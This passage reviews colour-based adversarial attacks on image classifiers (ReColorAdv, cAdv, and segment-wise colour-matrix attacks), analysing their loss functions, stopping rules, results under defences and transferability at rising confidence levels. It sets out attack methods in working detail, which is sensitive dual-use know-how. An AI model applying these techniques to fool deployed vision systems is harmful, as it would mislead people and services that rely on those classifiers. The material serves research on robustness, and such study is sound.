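The sum is zero when every colour shifts by the same amount, and it grows when similar colours move in different directions. The coarser grid for lightness serves the same purpose. Laidlaw and Feizi found that with a finer grid, the attack might turn the light parts of a white car green and its dark parts purple.

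The whole attack then minimises

$$f_u + \lambda L_{\text{smooth}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.05$$

while keeping every shift within a fixed limit. Here $f_u$ is the untargeted Carlini and Wagner loss with $\kappa = 0$. (Laidlaw and Feizi print its difference between logits with the opposite sign, which would suit a targeted attack with $y$ as the target. Zhao and colleagues restate it in the untargeted form.) The program takes 300 steps of projected gradient descent and keeps the result of the step with the lowest loss.

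Once the label has changed, only the smoothness term still affects the optimisation. It favours gentler functions, which usually only just change the label, so the finished pictures probably have true-class margins close to zero. Laidlaw and Feizi report accuracies and a measure of visible change, but no logits to confirm this.

### Why ReColorAdv is only partly unrestricted

In RGB, each channel of a grid colour may move by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so pure red can become slightly duller or pinker but not green. Interpolation averages the shifts of the eight surrounding grid colours, so no pixel can move further than the grid colours do. Every picture the RGB version can produce is therefore within an L-infinity distance of 0.1 from the original, about three times the usual limit of 8/255.

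Strictly, this is a norm-bounded attack with the added condition that pixels of the same colour all change to the same new colour. It is unrestricted in a looser sense, because its changes exceed the limit most defences are built for and it relies on their evenness to keep the picture acceptable. Laidlaw and Feizi wanted changes that people would hardly notice, and they criticise the hue and saturation attack for producing green skies and purple grass.

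The CIELUV version limits the change on each axis to 0.06 after rescaling to the range from 0 to 1. This allows a change of up to 6 units in lightness, which runs from 0 to 100. Laidlaw and Feizi give the limit on the two colour axes as 3 units, but their rescaling formula divides those axes by 200, which makes it 12. Because distances in CIELUV roughly match perceived colour differences, the limit permits larger RGB changes where they are less noticeable.

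Zhao and colleagues object that ReColorAdv sets its parameters in one space and constrains them in another, so the strength of the transformation can't be varied systematically. The criticism is fair for the smoothness term, which penalises uneven functions but doesn't limit how uneven they can be. It applies less well to the limit on colours, because ReColorAdv's parameters are themselves colours and the same limit bounds both the parameters and the pixels.

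### ReColorAdv's results on CIFAR-10

Laidlaw and Feizi attacked a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with ReColorAdv, with a pixel attack limited to 8/255, and with StAdv, which moves pixels slightly out of place. They also combined the attacks, applying them one after another to the same picture and optimising all their parameters together. The table gives the network's accuracy in per cent, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Where the last three columns include ReColorAdv, they use its CIELUV version.

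| Network | No attack | ReColorAdv, RGB | ReColorAdv, CIELUV | Pixel attack | ReColorAdv and pixel attack | All three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.2 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained against ReColorAdv | 88.7 | 43.5 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Trained against the pixel attack | 84.8 | 74.9 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| Trained against all three | 88.9 | 30.6 | 17.2 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
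| TRADES, a method for training against pixel changes | 84.4 | 81.3 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 22.0 | 5.7 |
| Ordinary training, greyscale input | 88.3 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

ReColorAdv is very effective against the ordinary network but adds nothing to the pixel attack, which already causes an error on every image. It is more useful against defended networks. The network trained against the pixel attack has an accuracy of 50.6% under ReColorAdv alone, 30.6% under the pixel attack alone, and 8.9% under the joint attack. If the two attacks ran separately and their failures were unrelated, the network would still classify about 18% of the images correctly under both, so the joint attack must find pictures that neither attack could produce alone.

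Laidlaw and Feizi prove, for a simplified case in which the function only brightens or darkens a grey image, that the joint attack can produce images that neither attack can produce alone. Suppose two pixels both have the value 0.5, the function can change brightness by up to 10%, and the pixel attack can change each value by up to 0.03. The joint attack can darken both pixels to 0.45 and then raise the first to 0.48. The pixel attack alone can't do this, because the second pixel has moved by 0.05. The function alone can't either, because it always gives equal pixels equal values.

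The joint attack also permits a larger total change, which makes it stronger. To see whether that change was more visible, Laidlaw and Feizi used LPIPS, a distance between pictures that is computed from a neural network's internal activations and correlates with human judgement. Adding ReColorAdv to the pixel attack raised this distance only slightly and sometimes lowered it. Later studies that showed people ReColorAdv's pictures are better evidence, because LPIPS is only a network's estimate.

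Training against pixel changes protects a classifier against ReColorAdv better than training against ReColorAdv does. In 2018, Hosseini and Poovendran had found that training against pixel changes gave almost no protection against hue shifts. The size of the change probably explains the difference. A hue shift can move a pixel across the whole colour range, while ReColorAdv limits the change to a few times the size used in training. Laidlaw and Feizi add that pixel-change attacks and ReColorAdv both alter pixels in place, unlike StAdv, which moves them. Neither kind of training helps much against StAdv.

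Networks trained against several attacks at once did badly, seemingly in part because the attack used in training was too weak. It took 100 steps, compared with 300 in the final test. The network trained against all three attacks had 18.0% accuracy under the pixel attack after 100 steps and 7.3% after 300. For the network trained against the pixel attack alone, the extra steps lowered accuracy only from 32.2% to 30.6%. The accuracy of 3.6%, which Laidlaw and Feizi call the lowest they know of after adversarial training, therefore reflects how the network was trained as much as the strength of the attack.

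Laidlaw and Feizi also tried other forms of the function on an ordinary network, at 100 steps. The standard RGB version reduced accuracy to 8.2%, and separate curves for red, green and blue reduced it to 9.3%. If each curve kept the same 25 points, the curves were nearly as effective with 75 numbers as the full grid was with 46,875, which suggests that the grid's extra flexibility matters little on this dataset. A version based on HSV reduced accuracy to 2.1%, but equal distances in HSV don't look equal, so its limit isn't comparable. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, they show examples that fooled Inception-v4 but give no success rate.

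### cAdv's colourisation network and hints

Bhattad and colleagues published cAdv in April 2019, two months before ReColorAdv. Their method chooses believable colours using a colourisation network already trained on a large collection of photographs to colour black-and-white pictures. The network takes the lightness channel $L$ of a picture in Lab and predicts the two colour channels. A user can guide it with hints, which fix the colour at a few scattered pixels, and a mask marks those pixels.

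The attack first separates the original photograph into its lightness $X_L$ and its colours. It takes hints $X_{ab}$ from the original colours at the places that the mask $M$ marks, and passes everything through the colourisation network $C$ and then the classifier $F$. Gradient descent changes the hints and the mask so as to lower a loss $J$ that measures how far the classifier is from predicting the target class $t$:

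$$\min_{M,\, X_{ab}} \; J\big(F(C(X_L, X_{ab}, M)),\, t\big)$$

The attack adjusts the colour hints using gradients computed back through the classifier and the colourisation network. Slightly changing a hint on a car door, for example, leads the colourisation network to recolour the whole door and perhaps the wall behind it, and the classifier's output shows whether the change helped the attack. Because the attack controls the colours only through a network trained to make them plausible, it can't easily produce the speckled noise of a pixel attack.

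Where the hints go matters, because some things can have almost any colour and others can't. The colourisation network gives each pixel a probability for each possible colour, from which the attack computes an entropy:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy is low where one colour is nearly certain, as it might be for grass, and high where many colours are about equally likely, as for a painted door. The program divides the photograph into eight clusters of similar colour and samples hints from those with the lowest entropy. These hints keep the grass close to its original green and leave the attack freer to recolour the door.

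Later that year, ColorFool used a hand-picked list of protected regions for the same purpose. Using entropy, as cAdv does, is more general because it also covers an animal's fur or a piece of fruit, and it needs no labels for the regions. But the optimisation can move the hints away from their starting colours, and as Zhao and colleagues note, cAdv places no bound on the result. The number and position of the hints control the attack's strength only indirectly.

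cAdv also leaves lightness alone. A classifier that saw only the lightness channel would receive almost the same picture before and after the attack, apart from small errors when a colour falls outside what RGB can represent. ReColorAdv may change lightness, and the last row of the table shows the consequence. Converting pictures to greyscale lowered the network's accuracy on clean images and barely hindered the attack.

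### cAdv's targeted success and its stopping rule

Bhattad and colleagues report that the white-box attack made an ordinary ResNet-50 assign the target class to nearly every ImageNet photograph they tested. This is a much harder test than the untargeted ones used for ReColorAdv and ColorFool. Random search over hue and saturation had produced the chosen label in only about a third of cases on CIFAR-10, which has far fewer classes than ImageNet.

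The attack stops when the classifier predicts the target class and that class's probability has changed by no more than 0.05 since the previous step. The second condition keeps the attack from stopping at the first narrow success if the probability is still rising quickly. However, it sets no minimum probability, so the attack can stop when the target class leads with a probability of only 0.4 if the last step raised it from 0.38.

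Probabilities near 1 stop the attack for a different reason. Above 0.95, the target class's probability can't rise by more than 0.05, so the attack ends at the next step that keeps the target class ahead and doesn't lower its probability. At 0.95, the next most probable class has a probability of at most 0.05, so the target margin is at least $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or 2.9 logits. The margin may be much larger if the remaining probability is spread over many classes, or if one step took the image far past that point. But the rule doesn't require the attack to continue from 3 logits to 10 or 20. cAdv's high success rate is therefore good evidence that colour changes alone can produce a chosen class, but only weak evidence of how large that class's margin can be.

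### Results under simple defences

Bhattad and colleagues also tested cAdv's pictures against three defences: JPEG compression, which discards fine detail; feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colour levels or smooths the picture; and an adversarially trained ResNet-152. They report that the attack remained effective against all three. Zhao and colleagues count this among the evidence that colour attacks survive such processing better than attacks that add faint noise.

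A plausible reason is that compression and smoothing remove the small differences between neighbouring pixels that make up a pixel attack, but leave a blue tint across half a photograph almost intact. ColorFool's colour changes are smooth too, but about a third of its successes, probably those with the smallest margins, did not survive light JPEG compression. cAdv's stopping rule may have helped it by moving most pictures a little further past the decision boundary.

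Two features of the test favour the attack. First, Bhattad and colleagues report a misclassification rate for the defences, which counts any wrong label. If the attack makes the network label a car as a fish, and compression then changes the label to lorry, the picture still counts as misclassified, although the targeted attack has failed. Second, the rate can include mistakes that the defended network would make on the untouched photograph. On CIFAR-10, for example, training against pixel changes lowered the accuracy of Laidlaw and Feizi's network on clean images by seven percentage points. A fair test would report the share of pictures that still receive the target label, along with the defended network's errors on the originals.

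### Whether drifting colours reveal a learned cue

A second version of cAdv gives the colourisation network no hints and changes the network's weights until the classifier predicts the target class, so nothing keeps the picture close to its original colours. A photograph of a pretzel took on green tints when the target was a golf cart, and a photograph of a car turned bluish when the target was a tench, a kind of fish. Bhattad and colleagues conclude that the added colours are common in pictures of the target class, such as the blue of the sea in pictures of tench.

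One explanation is that the classifier has learned a colour cue. Golf carts usually stand on grass, so green is weak but real evidence for a golf cart, and the attack exploits it. Alternatively, the classifier may be fragile in a more general way. Its logits may respond sharply to colour changes unrelated to any class, in which case gradient descent would find such a change for any target. The colours would then look meaningful only because an observer who knows the target can usually think of a reason for them.

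The tench is a good example of that danger. It is a freshwater fish, so the sea is an unlikely background. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a variant of ResNet-50 that adds up evidence from small patches of a picture, so one can see which patches count most for a class. For the tench, these often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because the photographs tend to show someone holding up the catch. If background colour were the cue, green would seem at least as good as blue. But cAdv attacked a different network, and some tench photographs may well contain blue water or sky.

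The tint may also come from the colourisation network itself, if blue and green are the colours it produces most readily when its weights change. Showing that the blue is specific to the target "tench" requires attacking the same car photograph with many other targets. If the photograph also turns blue when the target is "toaster", the tint has little to do with the tench class.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measure reliance on a cue more directly, by removing it and seeing how much accuracy falls. They suppressed colour by converting photographs to greyscale, texture by smoothing them, and shape by cutting them into patches and shuffling the patches. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when texture was suppressed, but only 28% when shuffling destroyed local shape. They conclude that networks trained on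 everyday photographs depend mostly on shape, while networks for medical images depend more on colour.

This makes it less likely that classifiers rely mainly on colour to recognise most ImageNet classes, but it doesn't rule out colour being a strong cue for a few of them. Burgert and colleagues chose mainly photographs that a ResNet-50 already classified with high confidence, and shape may have been enough to classify these without colour. Removing a cue also doesn't show what adding it would do. A network may recognise a tench in greyscale and still be more likely to predict "tench" when a lot of blue is added to an image without one.

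Laidlaw and Feizi's greyscale network is evidence for fragility. Its accuracy on clean images was 3.9 points lower than the colour network's, so colour helped a little on CIFAR-10. The greyscale network can't have learned to associate any hue with a class, yet ReColorAdv cut its accuracy from 88.3% to 4.1% through small changes in grey tones. A successful recolouring therefore doesn't by itself prove that a classifier relies on a colour cue, at least when the attack may alter lightness. cAdv keeps lightness fixed, so its successes must depend on how the classifier responds to colour, but that response could still be arbitrary.

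Applying the colours without using a gradient would help separate the two explanations. The test would tint copies of several hundred car photographs blue, red, green and yellow, all by the same fixed amount, and record the tench logit for each. If blue is a learned cue for tench, it should raise this logit on average, across photographs and across networks trained separately on the same data. If the networks are merely fragile, the tints should show no consistent order, because only a change fitted to a particular picture and network would work. The test needs to measure the tench logit itself because a tint may also make the car class lose its lead merely by making the car look less like a car.

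One could then retrain the classifier with the tench photographs recoloured at random, leaving the rest of the training data unchanged, and repeat the attack. If the blue came from those photographs, the attack should no longer shift cars towards it. One could also measure, over many pairs of source and target classes, whether the colours after an attack are closer to the average colours of the target class than to those of other classes chosen at random. Bhattad and colleagues' few striking examples are a good reason to run such tests, but not a substitute for them.

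Both explanations may be partly true. People also use colour as evidence. For example, a yellow blur on a tree is more likely to be a lemon than a plum. But they don't mistake a blue car for a fish, because they give more weight to its shape than its colour. A classifier that has correctly learned where golf carts are found, but misclassifies a pretzel because of a green tint, is giving far too much weight to a real cue.

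## Targeted colour transformations at rising confidence levels, 2020

cAdv could give a photograph almost any chosen label, but its stopping rule reveals little about how far ahead the target class can get. Chen, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images*, fixed the lead in advance. Their attack recolours a picture with a small matrix. On CIFAR-10 they raised the confidence level $\kappa$, the lead in logits at which the loss stops pushing, from 0 to 50 and recorded how much the pictures suffered. They also tested whether newly trained networks mislabelled the same pictures.

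### One colour matrix per segment

The attack treats each pixel as a column $p$ of red, green and blue values and replaces it with

$$p' = A p + r b$$

Here $A$ is a 3 × 3 matrix, $b$ holds three numbers between −1 and 1, and $r$ is the range of pixel values (1 if colours run from 0 to 1). $A$ and $b$ side by side form a 3 × 4 matrix $M$ with twelve adjustable numbers. The diagonal entries of $A$ scale the three colours, the other entries of $A$ mix one colour into another, and $b$ adds a constant to each colour. For example, if $b$ is zero and $A$ is the identity matrix except for one entry that adds a fifth of the red value to the green, a red pixel (0.8, 0.3, 0.1) becomes a more orange (0.8, 0.46, 0.1).

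The attack can apply one matrix to the whole picture, or divide the picture into segments and give each its own matrix. To form the segments, it assigns every pixel to the nearest of eight reference colours: black, white, red, lime, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. A longer list adds silver, grey and six darker colours, which makes 16 segments and 192 adjustable numbers. A segment need not be a connected region, so near-white pixels in a cloud and in a car get the same matrix.

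Fixed reference colours are quick to apply, but they create abrupt borders. On a scale from 0 to 255, a grey of 223 belongs to silver and a grey of 224 to white, so the attack may darken one and lighten the other. This would create a visible edge in a sky that fades from silver to white. ReColorAdv avoids this by interpolating between its grid colours.

If every pixel had its own segment, the attack could make any change a pixel attack can make. Chen and colleagues therefore see segmentation as a compromise between a pixel attack and a single matrix for the whole picture. A single matrix can make large changes but can produce few of the pictures close to the original, unlike a pixel attack, which can produce all of them but makes only small changes.

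Most of the results come from a combined attack that changes the colours and also moves the pixels slightly with an affine transformation, a 2 × 3 matrix that can shift, stretch, shear or rotate the picture. The search can start from the original photograph, its mirror image or a copy turned by 90 degrees. The attacks at rising confidence levels use 16 segments, start from the original photograph and include these small movements, so their results aren't for colour alone.

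### A loss that controls the true-to-target gap

For an original picture $x$ and its altered version $x'$, the attack minimises

$$-\text{SSIM}(x, x') + \lambda \max\left(-\kappa,\; Z_y - Z_t\right)$$

where $\lambda$ balances the two terms. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two pictures and averages the results. For a window with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ before the attack, $\mu'$ and $\sigma'^2$ after it, and covariance $c$ between the two,

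$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu\mu' + c_1)(2c + c_2)}{(\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + c_1)(\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + c_2)}$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical pictures score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

The second term resembles Carlini and Wagner's loss, but it compares the target only with the true class. It therefore controls the true-to-target gap, not the target margin, and becomes flat once the gap reaches $\kappa$, even if a third class has the highest logit. The two losses usually agree at the start, because the true class is the target's strongest rival. If another class overtakes the true class, Carlini and Wagner's loss would push down that class's logit, while this one would still push down the true class's.

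Chen and colleagues give Carlini and Wagner's loss in its usual form when they describe earlier work, and they say their own loss has the same form, so their program may differ from their formula. They list receiving the target label as a condition for the finished picture, but they report no targeted success rate. The attacked network labelled none of the finished pictures correctly. A positive gap is enough to guarantee that, so this result doesn't show that the network chose the target label.

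Once the second term is flat, the similarity term pulls the picture back towards the original, as Carlini and Wagner's distance term does. The gap in a finished picture should therefore be close to $\kappa$. The search takes up to 10,000 steps per run, or 50,000 for Inception v3 (a large ImageNet network), with ten runs to find a good $\lambda$. One good picture for Inception v3 can take an hour.

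For retraining, which needs many pictures, Chen and colleagues use a faster untargeted variant that they call PGDT, projected gradient descent on the transformation. It starts from the identity matrix $I$ and repeats

$$M \;\to\; M + \delta \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_M L\big)$$

where $L$ is the classifier's ordinary loss on the true class and $\delta$ is the step length. After each step, the program brings the matrix back within a parameter bound, for instance by clipping every entry to within a radius $\epsilon$ of the identity. Another version takes small inner steps until SSIM is back above a threshold. PGDT guarantees that the transformation stays within its bound but not that the label changes, whereas the optimisation aims for a given confidence and lets the quality fall where it must.

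A bound on the parameters can allow large changes to the pixels. Three entries of $A$ and one of $b$ affect each colour value. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ and colours from 0 to 1, each value of a white pixel can therefore change by up to $3 \times 0.25 + 0.25 = 1$, the whole range. Each value of a mid-grey pixel can change by up to 0.625.

### How far a shared shift moves the margin

An attack that must give the same change to thousands of pixels can't follow each pixel's gradient. To first order, a short calculation gives the cost of this. Let $m$ be the margin or gap that the attacker wants to raise, and let $g_i$ be its gradient at pixel $i$, with one number each for red, green and blue. If every pixel receives the same shift $s$, then

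$$m(x + s) \;\approx\; m(x) + \sum_i g_i \cdot s \;=\; m(x) + s \cdot \sum_i g_i$$

The change in the margin is the shift times the sum of the pixel gradients. It therefore depends on whether those gradients have the same sign, because even large gradients of opposite sign cancel.

A greyscale picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels. Suppose the margin's gradient has the same size $g$ at every pixel. A pixel attack can choose the sign of each change, so shifting every pixel by one grey level (1/255) raises the margin by $50{,}176\,g/255$, which we take to be 10 logits. If the gradients' signs are random and independent, their sum typically has a size of only $\sqrt{50{,}176}\,g = 224\,g$. Shifting every pixel one grey level in the same direction then moves the margin by about 0.04 logits, and a gain of 10 logits takes a shift of 224 levels, almost the whole range from black to white.

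| Signs of the pixel gradients | Sum of the gradients | Even shift needed for 10 logits |
|---|---|---|
| random | about 224 g | 224 levels |
| 51% agree | 1,004 g | 50 levels |
| 55% agree | 5,018 g | 10 levels |
| all agree | 50,176 g | 1 level |

If just 55% of the gradients have the same sign, the shift falls from an impossible 224 grey levels to 10. One grey level is a realistic scale for a pixel attack, since Carlini and Wagner could give ImageNet photographs any label they chose by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

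The full matrix adds a second way to raise the margin:

$$\Delta m \;\approx\; \sum_i g_i \cdot \big[(A - I)\,p_i + r b\big]$$

The $b$ term is the shared shift. The $A$ term weights each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own colour, so it can raise the margin when the gradients of reddish pixels agree and the rest cancel. Segments can raise the margin further, because each has its own gradient sum and its own shift. If the gradients add up to +300 in the dark pixels and −280 in the light ones, a shared shift can use only the net 20, but separate shifts in opposite directions can use 580.

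The calculation holds only near the original picture. Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit changes almost linearly between an original picture and its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but their adversarial versions were very close to the originals. Over a shift of 50 or 100 levels, gradients change, the strongest competing class may change, and many pixels reach pure black or white and can't move further.

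### Whether the gradients agree in practice

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a more general form of the random-sign result. If a picture has $d$ numbers and an attacker may combine only $m$ random directions, the smallest L2 change that alters the label is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the smallest unrestricted one, provided the boundary between the classes isn't too curved. For one even shift of a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture, $d$ is 150,528 and $m$ is 3, so the factor is again 224. The factor is 112 for one full matrix and 28 for 16 matrices.

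Colour changes aren't random directions, so the formula is a useful baseline. If a colour attack needs a much smaller change than the formula predicts, the gradients agree better than chance. Chen and colleagues report average L2 distances for their combined attack and for Carlini and Wagner's on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet with Inception v3. The prediction below assumes the colour matrices have 192 adjustable numbers.

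| Dataset | Combined attack | Carlini and Wagner | Measured ratio | Ratio for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.73 | 0.86 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| SVHN | 5.69 | 0.92 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| ImageNet | 20.08 | 2.55 | 7.9 | 37 |

Colour does about as well as random directions would on CIFAR-10, and almost five times better on ImageNet. The comparison is rough because the combined attack maximises SSIM rather than closeness in L2, so a colour attack could probably succeed with a smaller L2 change. The combined attack also moves pixels slightly. In addition, some segments are usually empty, which lowers $m$ and raises the predicted ratio. If a house number's colours fill only four segments, the predicted ratio for SVHN is 7 instead of 3.5.

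The baseline is also a concern, because Chen and colleagues' distances for Carlini and Wagner's attack are about 2.6 times those in the original paper, which reports averages of 0.33 for a similar CIFAR-10 network and 0.96 for Inception v3. With the original figures, the measured ratios become 11 for CIFAR-10 and 21 for ImageNet. The ImageNet ratio is still well below 37, so the sign of agreement there remains.

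Other measurements are consistent with a difference between the datasets. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest change that would alter a network's label, using only broad patches and then only progressively finer detail. For ImageNet networks, the change needed was much smaller in broad patches than in fine detail, while for CIFAR-10 networks it was nearly the same size at every scale. When they trained networks on images with the broad and fine patterns swapped, the directions in which the networks were sensitive changed too. The signs of the gradients therefore depend on what the network learned from its data and aren't simply random.

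Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, seem to have found the opposite. They added wave patterns of a fixed size to photographs, one pattern at a time, and ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks made many errors for all but the broadest waves. An even shift is the broadest wave, with frequency zero. But Yin and colleagues didn't fit the pattern to the photograph, while Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues searched for the best combination of many broad patterns. An ImageNet network can plausibly resist a uniform tint and still be fooled by a fitted arrangement of large coloured areas, which is closer to what 16 colour matrices produce. Such areas do carry evidence about the class, since a network that Yin and colleagues trained on ImageNet photographs blurred into blobs of colour still labelled over 30% of them correctly.

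A direct test would add up the gradients. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) come close in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*. They average the gradient over the three colours, then apply a Fourier transform to find how sensitive a network is to each frequency. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the coefficient at frequency zero is the sum of the gradients divided by 224. If the gradients' signs were random, this coefficient would be about as large as any other, so an unusually large value would show that the signs tend to agree. Their measure omits this coefficient because they compare patterns of different fineness, and a uniform shift across the picture has no pattern.

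### What a larger gap costs in image quality

Chen and colleagues first compared different numbers of segments, using colour alone. On a CIFAR-10 network with 78% accuracy, the adversarial pictures had an average SSIM of 0.848 with one matrix, 0.934 with eight segments and 0.941 with 16. On SVHN the averages were 0.635, 0.838 and 0.842. Most of the improvement came with the first eight segments, as one would expect if the main problem is that gradients from light and dark areas, or from differently coloured areas, cancel each other.

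They then ran the combined attack on CIFAR-10 at six confidence levels:

| κ | Average SSIM | Distance of the colour matrices from the identity | Distance of the affine matrix from the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.965 | 137 | 0.0046 |
| 10 | 0.920 | 201 | 0.0056 |
| 20 | 0.851 | 310 | 0.0075 |
| 30 | 0.765 | 430 | 0.0122 |
| 40 | 0.666 | 560 | 0.0225 |
| 50 | 0.583 | 718 | 0.0232 |

Colour matrices with small movements can thus open a wide gap, but each further logit tends to require a larger colour change than the last. The first ten logits add 64 to the colour distance, and the last ten add 158. If the first-order calculation held throughout, equal gains would need roughly equal changes. Part of the increase is probably due to pixels that have reached black or white, since only the others can still change.

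The colour distances are useful for comparing the rows but hard to interpret on their own. Sixteen matrices have 48 constants, each between −1 and 1, so the constants can contribute at most 7 to the distance. For the distances to be as large as reported, either the entries of $A$ must become very large or Chen and colleagues must have measured the constants in other units. The results also vary between runs. For what appears to be the same set-up at $\kappa = 0$, they report an SSIM of 0.965 and a colour distance of 137 in one comparison, and 0.953 and 213 in another. Differences of about 0.01 in SSIM, such as the one between eight and 16 segments, therefore mean little, but the fall from 0.965 to 0.583 is far larger than this variation.

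The affine movements are tiny. If coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the picture, as is usual with the software module Chen and colleagues used, a distance of 0.0232 moves each pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture by at most two thirds of its width. Even a movement this small blends neighbouring pixels, which a colour matrix can't do. At $\kappa = 0$ and with 16 segments, adding the movements raised SSIM from 0.941 to 0.965 and halved the colour distance, although the second of the two runs suggests a smaller benefit. Chen and colleagues didn't repeat the series without the movements, so it is unknown how much of the gap at $\kappa = 50$ colour alone could produce.

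SSIM also penalises colour shifts only lightly. Adding 0.2 to every pixel in a window of one colour channel doesn't change the variance or covariance, so the second factor of the formula stays at 1. If the window's average value was 0.4, the first factor is $2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 / (0.4^2 + 0.6^2) = 0.92$, so a plainly visible shift of 51 grey levels still scores 0.92. Doubling the contrast at the same average lowers the score to 0.8. Maximising SSIM therefore favours even tints, but a high score doesn't mean that people would find those tints natural.

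Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SSIM can be high for two pictures with different objects on similar backgrounds, but they decided against human tests because of the labour involved. This is a serious gap at the upper confidence levels, because an SSIM of 0.583 could belong to a garish but obvious horse or to a picture in which nobody would see a horse. In the second case, the classifier's label would hardly count as a mistake. Fazlija and colleagues later ran human tests with online participants screened for colour blindness. They tested only untargeted attacks, so their study doesn't show how people see a picture pushed towards a chosen class by 30 or 50 logits.

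### Whether high-confidence colour attacks transfer better

Chen and colleagues claim that their attack transfers better than Carlini and Wagner's, especially at high confidence. They drew 100 CIFAR-10 test photographs at random and made nine adversarial versions of each against the original network, one for every wrong class. They then trained a new network of the same type from scratch on the ordinary training data and measured its accuracy on these 900 pictures, with lower accuracy meaning more transfer.

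| Attack on the original network | Accuracy of the new network, κ = 0 | Accuracy of the new network, κ = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour matrices and small movements | 68.6% | 29.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L-infinity | 82.8% | 70.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 82.8% | 70.7% |

The new network had 77.1% accuracy on the full set of untouched test photographs, so its errors on the norm-bounded pictures at $\kappa = 0$ are about what one would expect on any 100 photographs, and those pictures apparently didn't transfer at all. Measured from 82.8%, the norm-bounded attacks at $\kappa = 30$ lowered accuracy by another 12 percentage points and the colour attack lowered it by 53. With only 100 photographs, a difference of a few points could be chance, but a difference this large could not.

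This comparison matches the two attacks on $\kappa$ but not on image quality. At $\kappa = 30$, the transformed pictures have an average SSIM of 0.765. Chen and colleagues give no figure for Carlini and Wagner's pictures at that level, but Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises the change needed to reach $\kappa$, and at $\kappa = 0$ its L2 distance was less than a quarter of the colour attack's. The colour attack may transfer better simply because it alters the pictures more. Bhattad and colleagues saw the same pattern within a single attack, cAdv, whose pictures were more likely to fool other networks and survive defences when the colour changes were larger.

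The comparison is fairer at $\kappa = 0$, where the SSIM values are nearly equal (0.965 for the combined attack and 0.971 for Carlini and Wagner's). The new network is still 14 points less accurate on the combined attack's pictures than on Carlini and Wagner's. This is some evidence that colour changes transfer better at similar image quality, although SSIM penalises uniform tints only lightly. A better test would raise $\kappa$ for Carlini and Wagner's attack until people rated its pictures as equally altered, and then compare how well the two attacks transfer.

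Heavily recoloured pictures may also be hard for any network, whichever one the attack targeted. Chen and colleagues did not run a simple control that would separate this from true transfer: applying to each photograph the matrices that the attack had found for a different photograph at the same $\kappa$. If the new network's accuracy also fell to about 30%, the damage would come from strong recolouring in general. If it stayed near 70%, most of the effect would come from fitting the colours to the photograph.

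The new network also has the same design and training data as the attacked one. Both are small and mislabel more than a fifth of untouched photographs. The test therefore doesn't measure transfer to a different or more accurate type of network. Like the tests of cAdv under defences, it counts any wrong label, so it doesn't show whether the target label transferred.

Raising $\kappa$ does not have a fixed effect on norm-bounded attacks either. Carlini and Wagner had achieved almost complete transfer on MNIST at $\kappa = 20$, but in Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the same attack at $\kappa = 30$ left the second network with over 70% accuracy. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports that on 18 ImageNet networks, a higher $\kappa$ improved the attack's transfer only slightly and lowered its success on the attacked network. *TREND* (2020) reports a clear increase in transfer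 between $\kappa = 0$ and $\kappa = 30$, along with larger L2 and L-infinity distances. Differences in the scale of the networks' logits may explain some of this variation.

Research on targeted pixel attacks gives better reasons to want a large margin. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports that under cross-entropy the margin between the target and the other classes soon stops growing, which limits transfer. Its remedies rescale the logits so that the loss keeps widening the margin. According to *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of transfer attacks, an earlier method maximised the target's logit for about 300 steps. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reports that this loss gives better transfer than cross-entropy. The best rescaling depends on the attacked network, however. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*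 (2024) found that dividing the logits by 5 suited a ResNet-50 and dividing by 10 a DenseNet-121, while a VGG-16 did better when the lead of the top class set the scale. These attacks normally fix the limit on pixel changes, so a larger margin doesn't require a larger change, whereas in the colour experiment the two rise together.

A bound in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) makes the role of the margin explicit. Let $\gamma$ be the target margin that a picture would ideally have, $\bar{D}$ a limit on the average disagreement between models, and $T$ the share of models that predict the target. Then

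$$T \;\ge\; \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{2\bar{D}}{\gamma^2}\right)$$

With $\bar{D} = 50$, a margin of 10 guarantees nothing, a margin of 20 guarantees that at least 75% of models predict the target, and a margin of 30 guarantees at least 89%. These figures assume that $\bar{D}$ stays fixed as the margin grows. That is doubtful for the colour series, because each higher level moves the pictures further from the training data, and two networks may well disagree more about such pictures. The bound also depends on the target margin, but the colour attack's loss controls only the gap.

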